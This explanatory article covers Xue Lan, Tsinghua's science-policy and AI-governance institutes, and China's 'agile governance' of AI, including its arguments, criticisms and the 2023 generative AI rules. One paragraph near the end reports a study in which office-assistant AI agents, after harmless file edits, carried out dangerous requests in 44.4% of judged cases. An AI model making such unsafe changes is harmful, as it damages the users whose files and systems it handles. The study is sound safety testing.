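# Agile governance of AI: Xue Lan and Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy

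## The Tsinghua institutes and Xue Lan's place in Chinese policy advice

Xue Lan (薛澜), a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence with quick, provisional rules that officials work out with firms and revise as they gain experience. He calls this agile governance (敏捷治理). Many academics hold similar views, but Xue also chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance, and he heads two Tsinghua institutes that supply the Chinese state with policy research.

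The older of the two institutes is the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua University, or CISTP (清华大学中国科技政策研究中心). This is the official English name, but other parts of Tsinghua have written "Chinese Institute" and "Institute of", and the Chinese name literally means "research center" rather than "institute". CISTP is separate from the university's Center for Science, Technology, and Education Policy, which dates from 2006. The younger institute is the Institute for AI International Governance, or I-AIIG.

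### From innovation policy to AI

Tsinghua set up CISTP in 2003 with the support of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and houses it in the School of Public Policy and Management. The institute is small, with just over ten dedicated researchers and about 40 research fellows, according to the university. It has worked on the National Medium and Long Term Science and Technology Development Plan, the state's long-range programme for research, and on a similar plan for education. It also did research for the revision of the Law on Science and Technology Progress, and studied China's innovation policies jointly with the OECD. Tsinghua says that central and Beijing leaders have commended the institute's recommendations, but gives no examples.

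All of this is innovation policy, the study of how a country gets more and better technology. AI is still not among the four research areas listed on CISTP's official page, which range from the globalisation of research to education policy.

The institute's work on AI began with measurement. The publication list on Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan* page includes several papers from the 2010s in which he and his co-authors used patents, publication records and data mining to assess how far China had caught up in solar cells, OLED displays and industrial robots. In July 2018 CISTP did something similar for the whole field of AI in the *China AI Development Report 2018*. The launch notice for the English edition, Schwarzman College's *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), lists four perspectives: technological development, market applications, policy environment and social impact. Xue was scheduled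 to present the report before a panel with speakers from Siemens, Hitachi and Microsoft's research arm in China.

CISTP found that China's AI sector had ample funding but few leading researchers. The sector drew 60% of the world's AI investment between 2013 and early 2018, according to China Daily's *China's AI industry gains momentum*. The institute counted 1,011 Chinese AI companies and 2,028 American ones, according to China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, and valued the Chinese market in 2017 at 23.7 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion), up 67% in a year. China's share of the world's AI papers had risen from 4.26% in 1997 to 27.68%, the largest of any country, and it held slightly more patents than the United States or Japan. But fewer than 1,000 of its 18,232 AI specialists ranked high on the H-index, a score based on a researcher's papers and citations. Synced's *New Report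 Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* (2018) also noted weak research on hardware and fundamental algorithms.

Figures of this kind help a ministry see how the country compares with its competitors. They are less useful for deciding what firms may do with the technology, the question Xue has since focused on. CISTP's work has shifted somewhat in the same direction. In June 2026 its 135th academic salon, chaired by deputy director Dai Yixin, featured the political scientist Laura Chaqués Bonafont and her research on 142 AI governance organisations in the European Union. CISTP's *活动预告|清华大学中国科技政策研究中心第135期学术沙龙* (2026) describes her research question as how states organise the expertise they need to govern AI.

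### I-AIIG and its ties to CISTP

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a university-level institute, outside any one school. I-AIIG's *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University* lists among its aims greater academic influence for Tsinghua and "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Xue is the institute's dean. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, chairs its academic committee. I-AIIG's *Academic Members* page also lists Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrolled AI, as a member of the committee.

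Much of I-AIIG's work is bringing people together. It hosts the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum and runs a youth bootcamp with support from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). In January 2026, it and UNDP's China office co-hosted a policy dialogue in Beijing. That April the United Nations University opened a research and training hub at the institute, as *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026) reports. In July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event on scientific cooperation.

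The two institutes are linked by shared personnel, but only two of their leaders hold posts at both. Xue directs both. Liang Zheng, an economist by training who worked on strategic research for the same long-range science plan, is deputy director of CISTP and vice dean of I-AIIG, according to I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng* page, and he coordinates the new UN hub from the Tsinghua side. I-AIIG's other vice dean is Xiao Qian, a former diplomat who later worked for the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian* page lists her second post as deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which is separate from CISTP.

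A publication from one institute does not necessarily represent the view of the other. The 2018 report came from CISTP. I-AIIG publishes an annual overview of AI governance, reports on its forum, and work on subjects such as shared computing infrastructure. Its researchers also write under their own names, sometimes with officials. *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* (张, 曾 and 刘, 2023), by two researchers with I-AIIG posts and a planner from Hebei province's science department, sorts AI risks into four grades by likelihood and severity, with medical assistance in the top grade and smart-home devices in the bottom one. Xue wrote his journal articles on agile governance with various co-authors, and neither institute issued them as its position.

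### The draft with Alibaba

I-AIIG has also written with Alibaba, a technology group subject to China's AI rules. In 2024 the two circulated a draft of *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach") for comment. Two of its four authors, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, work for Alibaba, and the other two work for I-AIIG. Liang and Xiao reviewed it. Xue neither wrote nor reviewed it, but he wrote or co-wrote eight of the twenty works in its bibliography.

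The paper argues that generative AI is only now turning from a tool into a set of products, and that nobody yet understands well how its risks arise. It warns that regulators who treat possible risks as if they had already arrived will regulate too early and too much, and make the industry less optimistic about its future. It therefore recommends patience and a flexible, agile framework. The paper takes loss of control and terrorist misuse seriously, and proposes an international scientific panel modeled on the one for climate change. But it concludes that risks come from development, that only development can solve them, and that not developing is the greatest risk of all.

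The draft also includes a box praising Alibaba's models, claiming that one had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese and another had beaten Meta's Llama 3. The draft also states that only front-line developers and users can directly perceive where the risks lie. This claim has some merit, since engineers do tend to see failures first, but regulated companies have an interest in regulators believing it.

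Readers of I-AIIG's case for light early regulation should know that Alibaba staff helped write it. Alibaba is very unlikely to have introduced the idea to Tsinghua, since the national expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) had put agile governance among its principles five years earlier. Xue also has an industry tie. The *Xue Lan* page on The Org, a commercial directory of company boards, lists him as an independent non-executive director of the computer maker Lenovo.

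### Xue's career and posts

Xue trained as an engineer in Changchun, then earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. He taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996. Besides technology policy, he studies crisis management. His co-written book *Crisis Management: the Challenge of the Transition in China* appeared in May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, and later books covered H1N1 flu and China's emergency response. A biography from SASE, an association of social scientists, also lists him as a member of the State Council's expert committee on emergency management.

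That background probably explains much of Xue's interest in agile governance. Officials in an emergency have to act before they know enough and then correct themselves, and regulators practicing agile governance do something similar. Xue was already writing about "adaptive governance" in 2018, in a paper on the UN's development goals. The same year, he and Zhao Jing, who later co-authored work on AI with him, proposed a model of Chinese policymaking based on its timing.

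Xue had access to China's top leaders before he worked on AI. In 2003 and 2011 he lectured at group study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The lectures are good evidence of his standing, but not that the leadership heard about agile AI governance from him, because both came years before CISTP's first big report on AI. Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident fellow, also lists him as a counselor to the State Council, China's cabinet.

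Since 2017 Xue has belonged to the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, one of his two posts that directly concern AI. The committee advises the government mainly on building up the AI industry. He was one of two professors on it, alongside five industry representatives, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one full meeting after the kickoff.

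Xue's other post, as chair of the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, matters more here. The committee advises the science ministry on principles and ethics. It has eight members, according to an author biography of one of them, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, at the bookseller Donner. It can publish principles but cannot enforce them. In June 2020, a year after the first set came out, Xue gave a partly favourable assessment of his own committee's work. He said that more companies had drawn up internal policies based on the principles, but that firms needed to do more, especially on user privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*).

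The same caution applies to what Xue says about Chinese policy in general, because although he knows the system from inside, he is also one of its advisers. In a July 2026 interview with the party newspaper People's Daily, available in English as Pekingnology's *China's AI responsibility* (2026), he said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI and that China quickly brings in laws when a problem emerges. In October, Xue (2026) presented Xi Jinping's speech at that summer's World AI Conference as a systematic answer to the world's shared concerns in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*.

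### How advice reaches the ministries

Senior officials in charge of AI often need outside help with it. State Councilor Liu Yandong, who oversaw the national AI plan that the State Council issued in 2017, had little background in technology and relied on the government's science agencies for detailed policy, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. Academics advise officials in several ways, and Xue has used most of them. A ministry may commission research before it drafts a plan or revises a law, and CISTP has earned much of its standing through such work. A ministry may also appoint a committee of experts. Leaders invite lecturers too. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu spoke to the standing committee of the national legislature about AI's social impact, in a talk translated in Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition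 and Policy*. Academics also help develop technical standards, alongside companies. The industry ministry's 41-member AI standards committee includes managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as listed in TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Experts have no decision-making power in any of these roles. Officials choose which advice to use, and because much of it stays private, outsiders find it hard to trace a given rule to a given adviser.

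Several agencies make China's AI rules. The science ministry coordinates AI development strategy, according to the US government study *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, and has also issued ethics guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and its standards. It shares the standards work with the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to China Policy's *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration*. The Cyberspace Administration has led on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. It also keeps the register of approved generative AI services, which held 117 models by April 2024. Xue's committee advises the science ministry, but the rules that AI companies must obey come mostly from the internet regulator, so crediting him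 with those rules would require showing how the committee's advice reached that regulator.

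## What agile governance means and why it is said to suit development

Xue offers agile governance as an answer to the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it. He thinks AI is a special case. In June 2026 he told Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast, that new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) used to come out about every six months and now come out every month or two, sometimes within weeks. According to Kuo's *Transcript*, he also said that biotechnology affects certain sectors while AI affects all of them.

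### Where the idea came from

The term comes from software development, not from Xue. Around 2001, programmers began using "agile" to describe their methods. Instead of writing a full specification and building to it, they released small working versions and corrected them as users complained. Scholars of regulation later borrowed the idea, and one essay in The Regulatory Review's *From Regulation 1.0 to 2.0* explicitly traces it to software. The World Economic Forum used the term in *Agile Governance* (2018), a white paper on policymaking, a year before China's national expert committee included it in its AI principles.

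The survey *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) called agile governance a "possibly novel" item in the Chinese list, but noted that an EU expert group was already writing about "agile policy-making". Chen Junji (2024), in *迈向敏捷治理*, describes Japan's version as a system of soft law, meaning guidance without legal penalties, that covers transport, finance and intellectual property.

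Xue and Zhao Jing set out their version of agile governance in a 2019 paper on emerging industries. They say regulators have to rethink the presumptions in existing law, how to assess risk, and how to balance interests. Ride-hailing, for example, raises all three issues. The law presumed that a car carrying strangers for money was a taxi. Nobody had the accident records needed to estimate the risk. Passengers gained from the new service, but licensed taxi drivers lost income.

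The paper then calls for changes to the principles of governance, the relationship between regulators and firms, and the tools regulators use. Xue's 2026 explanation follows the same outline, with a new mindset, partnership instead of hostility, and light-touch tools.

### The argument and its weak points

Xue's case has four premises:

1. AI changes faster than a government can complete a thorough rule.
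2. An early, incomplete rule that officials keep revising does more good than a thorough one that arrives obsolete.
3. Regulators need knowledge that firms have, and so should treat firms as partners.
4. Light, non-punitive tools correct most faults.

The speed of AI matters more for some rules than for others. A rule that lists technical features of models can go out of date within months, while one about who pays when a driverless lorry hits someone does not have to change with each new model. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a broader version of this objection in the 1990s, arguing that the internet did not need its own body of law any more than horses did. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues reply that general legal principles are not enough for AI, because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates systemic risks.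 They are probably right that AI needs some rules of its own. But opacity is a different problem from speed, and rules requiring tests and disclosure could stay fairly stable while the models change.

The argument for early, incomplete rules is that officials' usual process is too slow. They review all the evidence, consult experts and affected groups, and try to leave no gaps. By the time they finish, Xue told Kuo, what they are regulating has already changed. "You can't be comprehensive," he said. "You can't be accurate on everything." The economist Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, 2025), in *分布式AI治理*, gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act took three years and four months to go from first draft to entry into force, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

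Jiang also cites the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. A provisional rule may be a way out, since regulators can start controlling the technology early and improve the rule as they learn.

The usual objection to agile governance is that firms cannot plan around rules that keep changing. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, the legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) says that the flexibility of a closely related Chinese doctrine easily creates this kind of uncertainty. Xue seems to take the objection seriously. In remarks reported by Geopolitechs (2024), he said Chinese investors are short-sighted partly because they worry about unstable capital-market policy, and he asked for an AI framework that is "predictable" as well as agile.

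The two are compatible if regulators change the rules in a predictable way. They could set review dates in advance, say publicly what evidence would lead them to tighten or relax a rule, and give firms time to adjust. Liu proposes similar remedies, including open decision procedures, trials and stronger supervision of regulators. Defenders of agile governance can add that obsolete rules are also unpredictable, because nobody knows how officials will apply them to products the drafters did not foresee.

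A less common but seemingly more serious objection is that some early rules are never revised. The premise assumes revision, since it compares a revised early rule with a late thorough one. But officials move to other posts, firms build their products around the interim version, and those who benefit from its gaps defend them. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which argues for much the same approach, lists insufficient oversight and insufficient depth among its risks. Revision also requires staff who can keep up with the technology, and an agency without them will produce only the incomplete first rule.

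The argument for partnership is that firms and regulators both lack information. At the China Development Forum in 2024, Xue compared ordinary regulation to a game of cat and mouse, in which firms dodge the rules and the state looks for violations. He thinks this approach makes little sense for AI, because firms may not know what worries the regulator and the regulator may not know what risks the technology brings.

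The danger is capture, in which an industry gradually wins over the officials who are supposed to control it. Firms tend to explain a technology to regulators in their own favour, and the draft that I-AIIG wrote with Alibaba staff, which advised patience, shows how close the two sides can get. Regulators' need for knowledge also does not by itself justify partnership with firms. Jiang agrees that only developers really know how their algorithms run, but she concludes that the state should compel transparency and let public bodies or designated researchers obtain platforms' data.

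The best reply is that a regulator can compel answers only to questions it already knows to ask. An engineer who trusts an official may mention a problem that no disclosure form covers. Xue has suggested that AI firms learn from self-regulation in civil aviation and nuclear power. Aviation shows how to get this candour without giving up control. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while a separate regulator keeps the power to ground aircraft. Such a partnership is much safer than one with the body that writes and enforces the rules.

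The preference for light tools, such as guidance, warnings and requests to correct a fault, is probably the weakest of the four premises. Xue himself observed in 2024 that misusing AI costs little while preventing misuse costs a great deal, which is a reason to expect firms to skimp on prevention. A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution when it costs less than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the precaution costs 10 million yuan and the regulator catches one violator in five, the fine has to exceed 50 million yuan, far more than a warning would cost the firm.

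Concern for their reputation is also sometimes enough to make firms correct themselves. In early March 2025, Tencent rewrote the user agreement of its AI assistant Yuanbao three times in five days after users objected to a clause giving the company permanent, irrevocable rights over what they uploaded and what the assistant produced. Jiang, who describes the case, notes that the government said nothing throughout. But anyone could read that clause, and this kind of pressure works only when users can see the problem.

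Chinese experience outside AI shows a risk of lenient regulation. Nanjing's lenient treatment of long-term rental companies helped the new business grow, according to the case study *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新*. But oversight had not kept up when a major outside shock hit, the responsible agencies coordinated badly, and firms such as Danke Apartment collapsed.

Xue's defenders can answer that regulators should use light tools first and keep heavier ones for firms that ignore them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built their 1992 theory of "responsive regulation" on this idea. The answer is sound, but it makes the light tools depend on a credible threat of heavier ones. China is also a poor place to test light tools alone. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, analysed the text of AI policies from 2017 to 2024 and found that hard legal rules dominated and soft ones were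 scarce.

### Sorting AI by class

Even if most rules are quick and light, regulators need to know which applications call for stricter ones. Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao address this in a 2024 paper, *人工智能敏捷治理实践*. They argue that everyone now agrees that governance should be agile, but few have explained how a bureaucracy could achieve this. Government departments run on hierarchy and fixed procedure, so they handle uncertainty badly. Classification helps because it divides "AI", which is unmanageable as a whole, into parts that a department can deal with.

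Under the scheme, a regulator first places an application in a class according to the characteristics of its industry, then picks a combination of policies from the toolbox for that class. Xue, Jia and Zhao derive the dimensions for classifying applications by comparing how business develops and how technology advances in different fields of AI, and by reviewing international experience. The four-grade scheme by two I-AIIG researchers and a provincial planner instead ranks AI uses by how likely and how severe the harm is. Under Xue, Jia and Zhao's scheme, two equally dangerous applications could need different tools because their industries work differently.

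Driverless lorries and software that decides on bank loans are two examples. A lorry crash is sudden and visible, and investigators can usually trace it to one vehicle. Few companies make the technology, and a city can confine early trials to certain roads. The suitable tools are therefore trial permits, compulsory insurance, crash reporting and a gradual widening of the permitted routes.

An applicant who is refused a loan cannot tell whether the bank's software treats people from one district unfairly, because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. Road-style trials would help little here. Regulators would do better with regular audits of the results, a duty to keep records, and a right for applicants to have a person review the decision.

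In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied autonomous driving and financial AI. They found that regulation developed similarly in both, moving from local pilot projects to national standards, with strict data protection throughout. Regulators may therefore follow the same order of steps in very different industries, with classification mostly affecting what they do at each step.

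General-purpose models are harder to regulate by industry, because a single model can write code, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. Xue himself says that AI touches everything. The EU regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their size and capability, alongside its rules for particular uses. A scheme that starts from industries needs similar rules.

### How it differs from similar ideas

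Xue told Kuo that he wants to keep the function of governance and change how officials perform it, whereas deregulation removes rules. An agile regulator might well issue more rules than a traditional one, and issue them sooner.

Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) is harder to distinguish from agile governance. It has a firm legal basis in China, because Article 55 of a business-environment regulation in force since January 2020 requires the government to apply it to new technologies and industries. Liu Quan defines it as giving new businesses time to develop and room for error, and intervening in proportion to the public risk. On paper, regulators following it would tend to wait when a product is unfamiliar, whereas under agile governance they would tend to act early but gently.

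Chinese writers often blend agile governance with inclusive and prudent regulation. Qi Yudong and Liu Jian (2024), in *人工智能产业的包容审慎监管*, recommend graded risk classes, constant monitoring and collaboration among several parties, all of which would also fit in a paper on agile governance. This blending matters because an official who prefers to do nothing can then describe inaction as agile governance.

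Qi and Liu also make the regulatory sandbox their main mechanism. A sandbox, one tool an agile regulator might use, is a supervised trial in which firms may test a product under relaxed or special rules. Sandboxes began in financial technology. Lü Yue, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differ in basics such as their legal authority and what they may permit.

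Sandboxes also suit only part of a product's life. Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026), writing about electric vehicles, propose using them for the unknown risks of a new technology and switching to "trigger-based" regulation once it matures. China's 15th Five-Year Plan names both tools for emerging industries.

The EU's AI Act is the usual contrast to agile governance. It is a single law that covers many uses of AI and sets duties by level of risk. Its history partly supports Xue's case for agile governance, since the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and the EU has delayed them. But the delay is also a revision based on experience, though made through a slow legislature instead of a ministry. Lawmakers had also revised the Act before it passed, adding rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

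A voluntary code of practice spells out the details of the EU AI Act for the most capable models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes how developers who follow the code set their own risk tiers, including at least one for capabilities no model has yet reached, and choose the points at which they will test again. This is fairly agile, but the EU also has a law that firms and citizens can invoke against the regulator, a recourse that provisional guidance seldom offers.

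Scholars disagree about how to classify China's approach. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), both at Peking University's law school, describe the EU as paternal, the United States as a "night watchman", and China and Britain as regulating through partnership. Currie and colleagues associate Britain with "hybrid flexibility" and China with "state control". Both descriptions of China can be true, since a state may consult firms closely on how to reach a goal but give them no say in choosing it.

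Jiang's distributed governance relies less on the state than Xue's partnership, in which a regulator writes the provisional rule and revises it. In her account, firms, developers and users who agree on certain rules form communities to follow them, and use technical means to check on one another. Competition, shared standards and concern for reputation keep them to the rules. Jiang accepts that her communities cannot punish anyone, and she leaves malicious uses, military matters and compulsory transparency to public authority. The two proposals therefore fit together quite well, with hers covering the many small disputes that a ministry would never reach, like the one over Tencent's user agreement.

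Another answer to the pacing problem is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, reviewed 130 studies and concluded that reactive governance of AI fails. They propose pass-or-fail gates before release, where a good score on one value cannot make up for a failure on another. This is compatible with Xue's approach, because agile governance is about how often a rule changes and leaves open whether the rule applies before or after a product reaches the public. Regulators can revise a gate every six months, and China's generative AI rules already require some providers to pass an assessment before release.

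### The argument from the car

So far the case for agile governance is mainly that it does less damage to development than slow, heavy rules would. Xue also makes a stronger claim, that good governance helps development. Jiang quotes him as telling a 2025 conference that governance is an indispensable institutional support for AI's healthy growth, and not the opposite of innovation. He made this argument most fully in a speech at Tsinghua, published in July 2026 and translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026).

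In the speech, Xue attacks technological determinism, the belief that social benefits follow automatically as models improve. He says that outside a few sectors AI has produced much anticipation but little tangible progress. For example, he says reports claimed years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still struggle with who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. He also says Californian officials once told him that driverless lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes, where tired drivers cause accidents, but that they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed.

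His explanation is that a technology brings its benefits only as part of a sociotechnical system, which includes the infrastructure, institutions and habits around it. The car is his main example. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945 they became ordinary transport. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, but buyers also needed proper roads, petrol stations, loans and insurance, and the public needed driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law. Mass ownership after the Second World War created the American suburb.

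Xue compares today's language models to the engines of early cars. He says AI still lacks much of its equivalent of roads and traffic law, which includes computing power, energy, rules on data ownership, liability for failures, auditing and certification, sandboxes, and public trust. On this view, a hospital could not buy a medical AI product without a liability rule for it.

This argument is convincing for hospitals. A buyer who doesn't know who will pay for a mistake has good reason to wait, so a clear rule, even a fairly strict one, may lead to more sales than no rule. The argument works best where customers bear the risk and can refuse the product.

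The car is a weaker example than Xue suggests. Traffic rules came after the accidents, and more than a million people a year still die on the world's roads, according to an article on AI regulation from the business school CEIBS. The United States had no federal safety standards for new cars until the late 1960s, well after cars had filled the suburbs. Mass adoption required roads, fuel, credit and some basic traffic rules, but not safe vehicles. People bought dangerous cars in enormous numbers, and manufacturers had little commercial reason to make them safer until the law required it.

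Safety and development can therefore conflict, most likely when a precaution hurts the developer more than the resulting trust helps it. This happens when buyers cannot see the danger, or when it falls on other people, such as pedestrians. It can also happen before a product exists, if a laboratory has to choose between further testing and beating a competitor. Xue's argument gives a government good reason to stop assuming that every rule slows growth. It does not cover what to do when a rule does slow growth, and a regulator who expects safety and growth always to coincide will be slow to notice such cases.

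The conflict over the Californian lorries was different because the safety and commercial arguments both favoured adoption. By the officials' own account, the machines would have prevented accidents. The opposition came from people who stood to lose their jobs, and neither a liability rule nor a sandbox would have given them a reason to change their minds.

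## How far the idea has shaped China's AI rules

Chinese official documents on AI have contained the phrase "agile governance" since 2019, and Kuo introduced Xue to his listeners as one of the concept's "intellectual architects". The claim that Xue shaped China's AI rules combines three narrower claims that need different evidence. The documents are enough to show that officials use the phrase. Showing that officials regulate in the way Xue describes requires looking at how quickly they write and revise rules and how they treat firms. Showing that Xue or his institutes caused any of this requires a record of advice that officials then followed, or at least a change that is hard to explain by other causes.

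### The phrase in official documents

The committee that Xue chairs put agile governance last among the eight AI principles it issued in June 2019, after others such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. Under that heading, the committee asked people working on AI to respect the way the technology develops, deal with risks promptly, keep improving management and study the dangers of more advanced systems. The committee did not mention provisional rules or light penalties there.

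The committee gave the idea less prominence in its ethical norms of September 2021. Liu and Yang list the six basic requirements, which include human welfare, privacy and controllability but not agile governance. The phrase appears later, in an article under which people who manage AI should keep improving their methods and not chase quick results.

In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a more senior text, a set of opinions on ethics in science and technology. The offices made agile governance one of five basic requirements and defined it as adjusting methods and ethical norms promptly and responding quickly and flexibly to new problems. This is the official definition closest to Xue's, though it applies to medicine and the life sciences as well as AI.

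According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 State Council white paper on national security said the government aims for "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" in security-related technologies such as AI. The emphasis there is on reacting quickly to threats, with little on leniency towards firms.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 offers only limited support for Xue's case. Its section on regulating AI calls for graded management of applications, technical standards that officials can adjust, algorithm filing, security assessments and risk management throughout a system's life. Much of this is compatible with agile governance, but the section doesn't use the phrase. Sandboxes and trigger-based supervision appear in an earlier chapter on emerging industries, and only as measures for officials to "explore".

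Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi say this is the first time a five-year plan has proposed either tool for emerging industries. In their version of trigger-based supervision, a regulator monitors figures such as accident rates, complaints and product defects, and intervenes only when one of these figures crosses a set threshold. It then moves step by step from a warning to a recall or a penalty. This is close to what Xue recommends, but the two scholars designed it for electric cars, and the plan itself gives no such detail.

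Senior officials use the phrase "agile governance", but they used it to mean patience in 2021 and rapid response in 2025, so it is a poor guide to how they regulate.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The rules on generative AI are the best evidence that China regulates in an agile way. The internet regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes the changes between the draft and the final version as significant.

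| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
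| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to stop it recurring | Removal, retraining and a report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Assessment and filing | All services open to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension in serious cases | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension |

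Some of the draft was close to impossible to obey, because a language model generates text from statistical patterns and no developer could promise that all of it would be true. The final rules require developers to try to make the text accurate, but not to guarantee it. The new graduated penalties also match Xue's preference for using light tools before heavier ones.

The state kept firm control over what models may output and who may offer them. Zhang and colleagues write that providers covered by the assessment duty must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model's output upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. The narrower wording on assessment probably exempts few chatbots, since almost any public chatbot can influence opinion. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to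 everyone until the end of August.

The speed of the rules and their title, "interim measures", fit the theory of agile governance. But the large revision came before the rules took effect, after a month of public comment, and slow regulators revise drafts too, as the EU did with its AI Act. The harder test for agile governance is whether officials change a rule after seeing how it works in practice.

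The evidence here is mixed. In April 2025 the authorities issued a recommended national standard covering 31 categories of risk, with specifications ranging from training data to monitoring after release. They had clearly kept working on the problem, and they mostly added detail. This is consistent with Xue's view that agile governance is not deregulation, but it does little to support the idea that Chinese rules become lighter with experience.

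China's 2026 policy on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fits the theory better because it places lighter duties on low-risk uses. Deciding which uses are low-risk will be difficult. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as office assistants. Their test sequences began with harmless edits to files, and most later introduced a dangerous request. The agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of the judged cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 20.5% to 92.9%. Bisconti and colleagues also point out that the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on which files and tools it can access. A regulator would therefore have to examine the model and its permissions before classifying an office assistant as low-risk.

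### Counting binding and soft rules

Liu and Yang's study is the main quantitative evidence against describing Chinese AI governance as light. They searched official websites for policies issued between January 2017 and April 2024, using keywords such as "data", "algorithm" and "ethics", and kept 42 texts. They coded each by hand, in two rounds, for its subject, the people it regulates and the type of instrument. Twenty-two were laws or regulations, nine were plans, six were standards and only five were statements of principle.

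The count of instruments is weaker evidence against Xue than it seems. More than half of the subject codes concerned data protection, where the main texts are general statutes on privacy and data security. Among documents on AI governance as a whole, plans were the most common type, and Liu and Yang themselves describe that area as led by soft law. The publication dates support Xue on speed, since 35 of the 42 texts came out between 2021 and 2023. A binding rule can also be agile if officials revise it often, and the count doesn't measure how often they revise rules or how strictly they enforce them.

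They say that firms have had a fairly weak part in making policy, which is more awkward for Xue because it is the opposite of partnership. But this is an informed opinion rather than a result, because they coded whom each text regulates, not who helped to write it. Liu also works at the national standardisation institute, and standards are one of the soft instruments that the study finds in short supply.

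### The 2021 crackdown

China's treatment of the big internet platforms in 2021 is hard to reconcile with agile regulation. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion for forcing merchants to deal exclusively with them, and it stopped a merger between the game-streaming sites Huya and Douyu (王, 张 and 孙, 2022, *互联网反垄断与投资影响报告（2021）*). A few months before Alibaba's fine, regulators had halted the stock market listing of the company's financial affiliate, Ant, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects, which wiped out most of the industry.

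Several specialists reject the idea that this was a whim. Li (2022) says in *The Evolution of China's Regulatory Regime* that the central bank and other agencies had been tightening the rules on online finance before Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Many foreign reports treated that speech as the cause. Ruihan Huang, writing for ChinaFile, points to the merger of three agencies into a single market regulator in 2018, which gave the state the means to act. In a forum run by DigiChina, a lecturer at Leiden University objects to the word "crackdown". He notes that robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology were almost untouched, and that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021.

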